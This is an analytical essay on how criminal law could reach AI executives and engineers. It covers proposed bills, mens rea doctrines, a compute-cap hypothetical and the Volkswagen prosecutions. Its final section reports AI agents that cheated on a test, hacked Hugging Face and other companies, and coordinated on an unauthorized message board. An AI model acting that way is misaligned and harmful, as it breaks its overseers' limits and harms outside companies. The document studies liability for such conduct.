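In 2024, California legislators considered a narrower form of personal liability. Early versions of SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Perjury in California requires a wilful false statement and carries up to four years in prison, so an officer could have been imprisoned for lying about safety but not for taking risks. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, removed the perjury provision that August after the industry objected. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September, as Druzin and colleagues recount.

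The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, is much harsher. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026), and introduced it on 23 September, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government wrote safety rules. It would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

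Individuals who broke or tried to evade the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The individuals could include engineers as well as chief executives. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could punish Altman or Amodei, the head of Anthropic, only for what they did after it became law, contrary to NDTV Profit's headline.

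The definition of the banned technology may cause the most trouble in court. According to MeriTalk, superintelligence would include any AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This threshold is much lower than MIRI's, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet it. Neither MeriTalk nor Global News reports a mens rea requirement. If the bill did not specify one, the courts would probably supply it because, as Slabe notes, the Supreme Court presumes a fault requirement where penalties and stigma are severe. Prosecutors would then probably have to prove that the defendant knew what the system could do, which might be difficult if an executive had relied on internal tests that underestimated its abilities.

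Both news reports compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years for knowingly participating in the development of an atomic weapon without authorization. Legislators could still borrow the Act's phrase "participate in the development", which would let prosecutors charge an engineer without proving that she was in charge.

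The threat of dissolution could deter a company more effectively than any fine discussed so far. In the earlier illustration, OpenAI was worth $1.4 trillion and stood to gain $28 billion from a breach. If a conviction destroyed the company, a 2% chance of conviction would cancel out the gain. But executives might not believe the threat. Coffee argued that judges are reluctant to impose large fines because they harm employees, shareholders and customers, and dissolution would harm them much more. A government might well be more willing to imprison three executives than to shut down a service that hundreds of millions of people use.

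Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, even though its penalties might apply to people at his own company. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, so the bill is unlikely to become law soon.

### Prosecuting after a disaster

Slabe bases his proposed corporate offence, failing to prevent harm by an AI system, on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organization is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organization proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence. He would also count internal use as deployment, so the offence could cover an escape during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, if the harm were serious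 enough.

Slabe gives three reasons for preferring this offence to treating an AI system as an employee. First, if the system's conduct automatically counted as the company's, the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect the company's guilt. Second, a court would have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour by the AI, which could be difficult and expensive to prove. Third, prosecutors would have to fit the AI's conduct to the elements of an existing crime, whereas under the offence he proposes they would need to prove only the harm and its connection to the company's system.

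No executive would be a defendant under Slabe's proposed offence, but to show that its precautions were reasonable, a company might have to reveal who had seen a warning and who had decided to ignore it. Prosecutors might then use that evidence against an individual. Slabe does not object to punishing officers, and as a policy adviser in Australia he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which an officer can face up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death. He also cites *Dotterweich* and *Park*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done. His proposed offence would not enforce a compute cap, because a company that exceeded the cap without causing harm would not be guilty.

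The economist Dean Baker thinks prosecutors already have the laws they need to charge executives. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) argues that the heads of AI companies should face possible prison time for criminal negligence if they neglect safeguards and a disaster follows. He imagines an AI hacking a city's traffic controls and causing fatal crashes, falsifying the clinical trials of a dangerous drug, or destroying a bank's records. He expects the cases to come from state prosecutors because he does not trust the Trump administration to bring them. State prosecution also has the advantage that a president cannot pardon state crimes.

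Baker does not say which statutes a prosecutor would use. After the traffic disaster, a state might charge an executive with manslaughter or negligent homicide, but it would have to prove that the executive's own gross carelessness caused the deaths. In the Tempe case, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber or its engineers, even though an Uber test car had killed someone. The destruction of a bank's records would be even harder to prosecute as negligence, because carelessness that damages only property is rarely a crime.

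Baker compares reckless AI development to drunk driving, but the comparison supports a new law better than reliance on existing ones. In nearly every American state, driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% is an offence even if the driver gets home safely. Legislators have set no such limit for AI, so a prosecutor would normally have to wait for harm to occur before charging an executive with criminal negligence. A compute cap would work more like the alcohol limit, because a prosecutor could charge someone for exceeding a measurable threshold without waiting for harm.

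### The proposals side by side

The table gives the main terms of each proposal. "Open" marks a point that the published terms described above leave undecided or omit.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Mens rea | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | States | Failing to ban systems above 10^24 FLOPs | Open | Open |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | States, which must stop developers in their territory | Training above 10^24 FLOPs, or above 10^22 without approval | Open | Each state decides |
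| Scher and colleagues, Article IX | Researchers and organizations | Restricted research | Open | Proportionate and sufficient to deter |
| Scher and colleagues, footnote | Researchers | Pursuing superintelligence at humanity's expense | Deliberate intent | Open |
| Keep the Future Human | Executives and board members, alongside companies | Harm from highly capable, general and autonomous AI | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct for individuals | Criminal penalties in the worst cases, length open |
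| Harris and colleagues | Possibly anyone in the AI supply chain | AI accidents and weaponization | Open | Criminal and civil, details open |
| ControlAI | Developers, data centres and application builders | Operating without a licence or building prohibited capabilities | Open | Open |
| SB 1047, early versions | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | False certificate of compliance | Wilful falsehood | Up to four years in prison |
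| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Individuals and companies | Breaking or evading the ban or the pause | Open | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies |
| Slabe | Companies | Failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system | None, but reasonable precautions are a defence | Conviction, possibly with court-supervised reforms |
| Baker | Executives and companies | Disasters that follow from missing safeguards | Criminal negligence | Prison under existing laws |

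## The legal routes to convicting an executive or engineer

Most of these proposals do not specify mens rea, so it is hard to tell who could be imprisoned under them. American and British law offer several models, which differ mainly in how much the defendant must have known. Suppose a country caps training runs at 10^26 FLOPs, and three chief executives each approve a run that reaches 1.2 × 10^26. Alice has read an estimate showing that her company's run will break the cap. Beth strongly suspects that hers will but does not ask. Carol does not know that hers will, because her staff have given her a false figure that she has no reason to doubt. Each later signs a declaration telling the regulator that her company stayed within the cap.

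### Knowing that the conduct is illegal

Offences that require wilfulness are among the hardest to prove, because prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful as well as that they took part in it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998). Sillasse Bryan, who had no licence to deal in guns, got other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners. There was no evidence that he had heard of the licensing law, but he plainly knew that he was doing something illegal, and the Court held that this was enough. His offence carried up to five years in prison, while a wilful violation of US export-control law carries up to 20.

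The Supreme Court made an exception for "highly technical statutes", such as tax laws, that might lead to convictions for apparently innocent conduct. Under these statutes, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew of the specific legal duty. In tax cases, an honest misunderstanding of the law can be a defence even if it is unreasonable.

A defence lawyer would probably argue that a compute cap belongs in the same category, since training a model is not obviously wrong and only a number separates a lawful run from a criminal one. This argument would not help Alice, who knows both the cap and the estimate, but it might help an engineer who runs a final stage of reinforcement learning and sincerely believes that only the original training counts towards the cap. A legislature could remove most of this defence by requiring that the defendant acted "knowingly" instead of "wilfully".

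Executives often argue that their lawyers approved the conduct. According to CaseMine, a legal commentary site, this defence requires that the defendant disclosed all the pertinent facts to the lawyers and relied on their advice in good faith. Alice could not use it if she had asked her lawyers about a run of 9 × 10^25 operations without disclosing the run's true size.

### Helping or agreeing to break the rule

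A large training run needs many people, and if the run is illegal, prosecutors can charge those who help as well as the person who gives the order. Under federal law, someone who aids a crime faces the same maximum penalty as the person who commits it. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), quoted by Just Security, prosecutors must prove that the helper did something that furthered the offence and intended to help commit it.

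The defendant in *Rosemond* took part in a drug deal during which somebody fired a gun. The Court held that he was guilty of aiding the gun offence only if he had known about the gun early enough to walk away. An engineer who learns halfway through a run that it will break the cap, and keeps it going, has had that chance, unlike one who finds out after the run has finished.

Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime and an intent that someone carry it out, but the crime does not have to succeed. If Alice and her head of training agree to exceed the cap and one of them reserves the chips, both could be guilty even if inspectors stop the run at 5 × 10^25. Federal courts can also hold conspirators responsible for foreseeable crimes that their partners commit to advance the plan, so an engineer who joined the agreement might be liable for a false declaration that a colleague filed. The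 general federal statute sets a maximum of five years in prison, though some laws, including the export-control statute, punish conspiracy as severely as the offence itself.

The usual defence is that the defendant did not mean to help anyone commit a crime. It should protect an engineer who maintains the software that schedules every job in the company's data centres. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", according to Just Security. He was talking about digital assets but added that the law was technology neutral.

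Beth would be difficult to convict of conspiracy. A court can treat her deliberate ignorance as knowledge of a conspiracy's aims but, as CaseMine notes, not as proof that she agreed to join it.

### Suspecting and not asking

Prosecutors would more likely accuse Beth of wilful blindness. Courts treat it as knowledge, so the maximum penalty is the same as for the underlying offence. Its other names include "conscious avoidance" and the "ostrich" instruction, the latter after the direction that judges give to juries (Simons, 2022).

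The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer from the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell the copy in the United States. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, did not tell the lawyer about the copying, and the lawyer failed to find SEB's patent. The justices could see no motive for Sham's silence other than to let him later deny knowing about the patent.

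Under the Court's test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Recklessness is not enough. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak but upheld the verdict.

In a compute case, whether the "high probability" test is met might depend on arithmetic. Suppose Beth knows that the run used 100,000 chips for five weeks and that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, that is about 3 × 10^26 operations. Chips in large training runs often average around 40% of full speed, which gives 1.2 × 10^26. If Beth understands these figures, she almost certainly believes that the run broke the cap. If the run had lasted two weeks, the same estimate would be about 0.5 × 10^26, and a vague worry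 would not satisfy the test.

It is less clear whether failing to ask counts as a deliberate action. In *United States v. Macias* (2015), summarized by Justia, a bus company owner was paid to move money to Mexico and claimed not to know that it came from drug sales. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed his drug-conspiracy conviction because his job did not require him to know the money's origin. According to Export Law Blog, the judges' example of active avoidance was a hypothetical landlord who fears that his tenants are drug dealers and changes his route to work to avoid passing the house. If Beth did nothing comparable, *Macias* would be her best precedent.

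The same court was harder on a business owner in August 2026, in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026). Musselman, a chiropractor, owned a medical practice whose staff stuck pain-relief devices onto patients' ears. The practice billed Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, under a code for surgical implants. It received about $6,500 for each device, which had cost it $500 or less. Six employees questioned the code. Musselman asked the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant who did work for his company. The consultant told her the code was correct.

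The judges held that a jury could find Musselman, as the owner who oversaw billing, had a heightened obligation to investigate. Her inquiries were not enough because she had asked people with an interest in the answer and never contacted Medicare. She received 20 months in prison for the wider billing fraud. The trial judge, however, had found it a close call whether to give the ostrich instruction.

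Beth resembles Musselman more than Macias, since a chief executive who approves an enormous training run is responsible for knowing whether it is legal. Her position would be much the same if she had asked only the researchers whose bonuses depended on the run. A junior engineer with no responsibility for counting operations could more plausibly be compared to Macias. The Ninth Circuit (2016) went further in a decision that is not binding precedent, finding that a jury could infer deliberate ignorance from the silence of a man who accepted $200 from strangers to unload unidentified cargo on a deserted beach at midnight.

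Defendants usually reply that they were careless or honestly believed that everything was lawful. Justice Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, pointed out that a person can see a high probability of wrongdoing and still conclude that there is none. He thought judges should not replace the knowledge a statute requires with something just as blameworthy. He also thought the doctrine was often unnecessary, because attempts to avoid evidence can themselves suggest actual knowledge. For example, if Beth had cancelled a briefing on the size of the run, a jury might conclude that she already knew what it would reveal.

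Carol had no suspicion to ignore, and prosecutors could not convict her by adding together what her employees knew.

### Signing a false declaration

A prosecutor who cannot prove who exceeded the cap may still be able to convict someone of lying about it. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The statement need not be under oath, and the usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The businesswoman Martha Stewart spent five months in prison after a jury convicted her in 2004 of offences that included lying to investigators about a share sale. Prosecutors never charged her with criminal insider trading over the sale.

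Alice's declaration would be a straightforward violation. Beth could also be guilty if a jury found that she was wilfully blind to the truth. Carol has the standard defence, because she believed what she signed.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 906 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files reports with the US securities regulator to certify personally that its financial reports comply with the law and fairly present its finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer did so wilfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million. Legislators could write a similar offence for declarations about training runs, which section 906 does not cover.

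An executive's signature on a financial report does not prove that the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005.

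Legislators could weaken this defence by changing what the officer has to certify. Another part of Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302, requires officers to state that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. A compute declaration could similarly state that the signatory had obtained and read an independent count of the operations. Beth would then be lying about her own actions, which are much easier to prove than her suspicions. Carol would also be lying if she had signed without getting the count.

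### Having the power to prevent the violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors need only show that a violation occurred and that the officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct it but did not. In *Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the general manager of a company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs, even though the jury could not agree on a verdict against the company.

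John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain that, according to the Supreme Court, had about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors found evidence of rats in its warehouses more than once. Park said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates, but a jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1975. Marler's *Under U.S. v. Park, why would you ever risk being a Food Company CEO?* gives his fine as $50 per violation, which came to $250 for the five counts.

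According to the case summary on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, an officer must find and correct violations and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. An officer can defend herself by claiming she was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation.

Prosecutors have since used the doctrine to send people to prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010. Midpage's *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) mentions rodent infestations, falsified records and the bribery of an inspector. The DeCosters pleaded guilty, admitting that they had the authority to prevent the contamination but not that they had known about it. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Cetient's *United States v. Austin DeCoster* gives the maximum prison term for the misdemeanour as one year. Barnes &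 Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld* reports that the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences two to one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Both judges in the majority considered the DeCosters at fault. The lead opinion concluded that they had negligently failed to prevent the outbreak, and the other judge wrote separately that the doctrine requires at least negligence. If later courts agree, Carol could escape conviction by showing that she had careful checks in place and that her staff deceived her anyway. On a stricter reading, she would have to show that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

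The doctrine does not apply to every federal crime, and Congress would probably have to extend it to a compute cap explicitly. The penalty would also have to be low, because a court would be unlikely to let a prosecutor seek 20 years for Carol given the presumption of fault that Slabe describes. Even a light sentence may have other consequences. Three executives of the drug company Purdue pleaded guilty under the doctrine in 2007 and avoided prison, but the government excluded them from federal health programmes.

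An ordinary engineer faces little risk under this route because she lacks the authority to stop a run. An engineering manager who can stop one might be liable, since the test depends on authority rather than job title.

### Naming the responsible person in advance

Some regulators avoid arguments about who was in charge by making companies name the person responsible in advance. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016, each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can impose civil penalties on a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area.

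Under section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, a senior manager commits a crime if she takes part in a decision that causes her bank to fail, or does not prevent such a decision, while aware that it might have that effect. Her conduct must also fall far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in her position. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone with the offence. The offence requires a bank failure, which is rare, and proof that a particular decision caused the failure.

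A version for AI would be similarly difficult to use, because it would apply only after a disaster. But its mental requirement would be easier to meet than that of wilful blindness, because Beth would only need to be aware of a risk, not convinced that it would probably materialize.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 offers a closer model for compute declarations. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from an online service and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company commits an offence by ignoring the demand or knowingly giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent the offence is also guilty. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison. A manager has a defence if she had been in the post too briefly to act or did not know the company had named her.

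Under such a law, Beth would almost certainly be guilty, since asking for the figures is an obvious reasonable step. Carol's guilt would depend on how carefully she checked the figure her staff gave her.

American arms-export rules also rely on a named person. A company that applies for a licence must have an "empowered official", an employee in a policy or management role who signs the applications and understands the penalties for breaking the rules. The official has independent authority to investigate any proposed export and to refuse to sign without being penalised. No offence applies only to empowered officials, but like anyone else, they face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully breaking the rules or lying in an application. The separate rules on AI chip exports do not require such an official.

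A compute cap could use this arrangement and give one person the power to stop a run, but the company might appoint someone expendable. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who interviewed pharmaceutical executives for a 1984 book, heard of companies that had arranged their lines of responsibility so that a particular vice-president would go to jail if anything went wrong. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the chief executive to sign as well.

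### The three chief executives compared

The table assumes that a legislature has adapted each model to the compute cap. The prison terms are those of the existing laws.

| Route | Maximum prison term | Alice knew | Beth suspected and did not ask | Carol knew nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful violation | 5 years in *Bryan*; 20 under export-control law | Guilty | Not guilty, unless wilfully blind | Not guilty |
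| Aiding or conspiracy | Same as the offence for aiding; usually 5 years for conspiracy | Guilty if she helped or agreed with others | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Wilful blindness | Same as the offence | Unnecessary, since she knew | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| False statement | 5 years | Guilty | Probably guilty | Not guilty |
| Personal certificate | 10 years, or 20 if wilful | Guilty | Probably guilty; guilty if she falsely certified a check | Not guilty, unless she falsely certified a check |
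| Responsible corporate officer | 1 year | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty unless powerless, or possibly unless careful |
| Section 36 model | 7 years | Guilty only if she foresaw a disaster that followed | Guilty only if she foresaw a disaster that followed | Not guilty |
| Online Safety Act model | 2 years | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if she failed to take reasonable steps |
| Empowered official | None for the role itself | Guilty under the ordinary rules | Depends on wilful blindness | Not guilty |

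Alice is guilty under almost every route, so the choice of route matters mainly for Beth and Carol. Carol could be convicted only under the routes with the shortest sentences, unless she lied about her own checks in a certificate.

### Whether it is fair to convict someone who did not know

The DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Park*, arguing in their petition (published by FDA Law Blog) that the doctrine criminalized a broad range of innocent conduct, invited arbitrary enforcement and failed to give fair warning. The Cato Institute (2015), a libertarian think tank, had told the appeals court that if officers could go to prison under the doctrine, every executive could reasonably fear imprisonment for acts outside her control.

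Carol's case supports this objection. The threat of prison cannot make her stop a breach she does not know about; it can only make her check more carefully beforehand. If she has already checked as carefully as anyone reasonably could, convicting her punishes someone who did nothing wrong and teaches other executives nothing useful.

In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court reasoned that somebody has to bear the risk, and that officers can at least inform themselves, whereas the public is helpless. In *Park*, it accepted that the duty might be onerous but thought the public could expect it of people who voluntarily take positions of authority. If an officer produces evidence that she was powerless to prevent the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she wasn't.

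That defence addresses Cato's point about control better than Carol's point about knowledge, and courts have applied it narrowly. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), the president of a Hawaii food company blamed a delay in obtaining materials for a cage to keep birds away from his rice. The appeals court rejected the defence because he could have thought of the cage earlier. Carol could have stopped the run with a single instruction, so a court would probably ask why she had no way of discovering that her staff were lying.

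The duty would be easier for a developer's chief executive to meet than it was for Park, who could hardly inspect every warehouse himself. A developer is likely to have few runs near the cap, and its chief executive could demand an independent count for each. Under an offence of failing to take reasonable steps, like the one in the Online Safety Act, she would be guilty if she neglected to demand the counts, but not if a count was falsified despite her precautions. The same duty would be harder to justify for a ban on research, because a chief executive could not review every small experiment her employees ran.

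## Tracing a breach of a compute cap to a person

Alice, Beth and Carol were easy to identify because each approved a single run herself. At a large AI developer, the people who make the decisions behind a training run may never discuss it with one another. Researchers choose the model and the data, an infrastructure team allocates the chips, finance staff release the money, and a compliance team deals with regulators. The chips may belong to a cloud company, whose staff can see how heavily a customer is using them but not necessarily what the customer is using them for.

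Business ethicists call it the "many hands" problem when a company does something wrong but no single person is clearly responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that AI agents make the problem worse, because an agent may act on a mixture of instructions from its developer, its user and other agents.

AI developers already give such agents a lot of work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that figure. Humans supervised the work, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of the company's training runs began without human approval. But investigators who trace a particular decision will increasingly find that a model made it.

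### A run that three managers approved

Suppose the law caps training at 10^24 FLOPs, as in the MIRI draft, and counts all the computation that goes into a model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act uses a cumulative count for its own, higher threshold. Daniel approves a run of 8 × 10^23 and then moves to another project. Erin takes over and approves an extension of 1.5 × 10^23 so that the model can train on more data. A month later, Frank approves another 1.5 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning and tells an AI agent to start the job when enough chips are free. The total reaches 1.1 × 10^24, 10% over the cap. Each manager looked only at the request they were approving, and nobody added up the three figures.

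If the jobs used 1,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the original run took about 23 days and each extension a little over four days. The model crossed the cap about 35 hours into the last job, which then ran for nearly three more days.

Daniel and Erin probably committed no offence. When Erin's extension finished, the total was still 5% below the cap, and neither had agreed with Frank to go further. Frank instructed the agent to start the job that broke the cap, so a court would probably treat the agent much like a timer. Frank would have a better argument if he had only asked for a more capable model and the agent had extended the run without being told to.

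None of the three knew the total, so prosecutors could not convict any of them if the offence requires knowledge. They could not rely on wilful blindness either, because nobody suspected a breach.

But several people should have known. Frank should have asked how much computation the model had already used. The infrastructure team had the figures for all three jobs. The head of research had set up an approval process that never added up the computation used. If the law required only negligence, a jury might convict Frank or the head of research, though each could blame the other. The head of research would also be the most likely defendant under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, since she had authority over all three managers.

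Investigators would have to reconstruct all this from the company's records:

| Record | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval forms | Who approved each job, when, and its planned size | How much computation the job really used |
| Scheduler logs | About 764,000 chip-hours of use, and the account that started each job | How efficiently the chips worked, and who was behind the agent's account |
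| Budgets and cloud bills | That one project paid for all three jobs, at a cost of about $1.5 million if a chip-hour costs $2 | The number of operations |
| Model settings | The size of the model and the amount of training data, from which an engineer can estimate the operations | Whether anyone made that estimate |
| Messages | Who asked about the cap, and who warned whom | Anything people said aloud or deleted |

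Messages are the evidence most likely to prove knowledge. Suppose that two days into the last job, an infrastructure engineer writes to Frank that the model has already passed 10^24. If Frank stops the job immediately, he has a good defence, because he learned of the breach only after it had happened. If he reads the message and lets the job finish, he is knowingly training above the cap and is in much the same position as Alice.

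The prosecution would also have to prove that the run broke the cap. The chips could have performed 2.75 × 10^24 operations if they had run at full speed throughout, and the figure of 1.1 × 10^24 assumes that they averaged 40% of that speed. If a defence expert persuaded the jury that the average might have been 36%, the total would fall to 9.9 × 10^23 and there would be no offence. Prosecutors could answer with a second estimate based on the model settings. Training usually takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a short piece of text) in the data, so a model with 30 billion parameters that trained on 6.1 trillion tokens would have used about 1.1 × 10^24.

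### Why a company can know what none of its employees knows

When the defendant is a company, American prosecutors can combine what different employees knew to show what the company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not report these withdrawals, although the law required banks to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

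The federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that "corporations compartmentalize knowledge, subdividing the elements of specific duties". Without such a rule, which lawyers call the collective knowledge doctrine, a company could avoid guilt by making sure that no single employee knew all the facts.

The doctrine fits the compute example well. Daniel knew about 8 × 10^23 operations, Erin and Frank each knew about 1.5 × 10^23, and the compliance team knew the cap. A court could combine what they knew and find that the company knew it had broken the law. That might not be enough for an offence requiring wilfulness, for which the Boston court also looked for something like flagrant indifference to the bank's duties. Not all courts accept the doctrine. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington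 rejected a collective knowledge instruction in a civil fraud case against SAIC, a government contractor.

Prosecutors cannot use the doctrine against Frank. Courts pool employees' knowledge because a company has no mind of its own. Frank is an individual who did not know the total, so convicting him on pooled knowledge would punish him for what Daniel and Erin knew.

Krook describes an Australian theory, "systems intentionality", that would let courts infer a company's state of mind from its policies and working practices. Under this theory, an AI company whose approval form had no space for a running total of compute might count as reckless. Like collective knowledge, the theory is useful against companies because nobody has to find a guilty individual, but this also means it does not help prosecutors convict one.

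### Volkswagen's engineers and managers

Volkswagen is the best-known recent case in which prosecutors traced a technical breach inside a very large company to individuals. The company sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The fraud became public in the United States in September 2015.

American courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees in 2017. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software used to cheat emissions tests, received 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years and a $400,000 fine. Schmidt's crime was mainly helping to deceive regulators once they had started asking questions, and he had not designed any of the software. Both men pleaded guilty, but Liang also cooperated with prosecutors, which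 may explain part of the difference between their sentences.

German courts took much longer. In May 2025, after 175 hearing days, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison. The judge said that Hadler could easily have stopped the scheme, according to Claims Journal (2025). Hanno Jelden, who had taken part in the 2006 meeting that approved the software, received two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences, according to *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025). A department head who had been the first to admit the fraud to the American authorities received a year and ten months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the most senior of the four, received the shortest sentence, a year and three months, because the evidence showed only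 that he had learned of the software in 2013.

According to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), the court convicted each man only for the period after he knew about the software. It therefore relied on each man's own knowledge, not on collective knowledge. The judge accepted that many people had developed the engines, dividing the work within a strict hierarchy, and said that some who had played key roles were not on trial. But he did not accept the division of labour as an excuse for those who knew what they were contributing to.

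The engineers said that their superiors had imposed the cheating on them over their objections. Heise online's *Emissions fraud* reports that the managers replied that they had only told the engineers to solve the problem, never to do so illegally. Schmidt similarly told an American judge that he had followed a script approved by management and a company lawyer. An employer's order is not normally a defence to a crime in either country, though it can reduce the sentence. Claiming to have followed orders may even help the prosecution, since an engineer who says he objected to the software admits that he knew what it did.

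The managers' argument is harder to defeat, because a demand for results is not in itself an order to break the law. Prosecutors can avoid the question of who gave the order by charging managers with failing to stop the offence once they knew of it. A Munich court found that Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, had halted sales far too late. He had not ordered the manipulation, but the court gave him a suspended sentence of a year and nine months and made him pay €1.1 million. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction in December 2025, according to wallstreet-online's *Urteil gegen Ex-Audi-Chef ist rechtskräftig*. Frank would be in a similar position if he had read the engineer's message and let the job continue.

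The German prosecutors have also charged people outside the company. The defendants in a trial scheduled to start in April 2026 included a supplier's staff, and the charges included aiding fraud, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Betrugsprozess* (2026). A cloud company employee who knew that a customer's run was illegal and kept supplying the chips might face a comparable charge.

Still, the four Braunschweig convictions were not final in late November 2026 because appeals were pending. onvista's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026) reports that the court had scheduled another trial, of seven former managers and employees, to run from 24 November until December 2028, more than thirteen years after the fraud came to light. The case against Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, is provisionally closed because he is unfit to stand trial, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal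 mit fünf Angeklagten*. He denies any criminal responsibility.

The Volkswagen case is encouraging for prosecutors who want to punish a deliberate breach of a compute cap, but it is little help with a breach like Frank's, where three ordinary approvals happen to add up to more than the cap. Software that recognizes an emissions test has no innocent explanation, so anyone who understood it knew that something was wrong. The three approvals would give nobody a comparable warning.

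### When an AI agent breaks the rule

When a manager tells an engineer to solve a problem and the engineer breaks the law to do it, prosecutors can at least charge the engineer. If the manager gives the task to an AI agent instead and it does the same thing, there may be nobody to charge.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised this difficulty in practice. AI agents that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a test. They also hacked at least one other company. Slabe cites an investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face did not sue and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed intrusions by their own agents.

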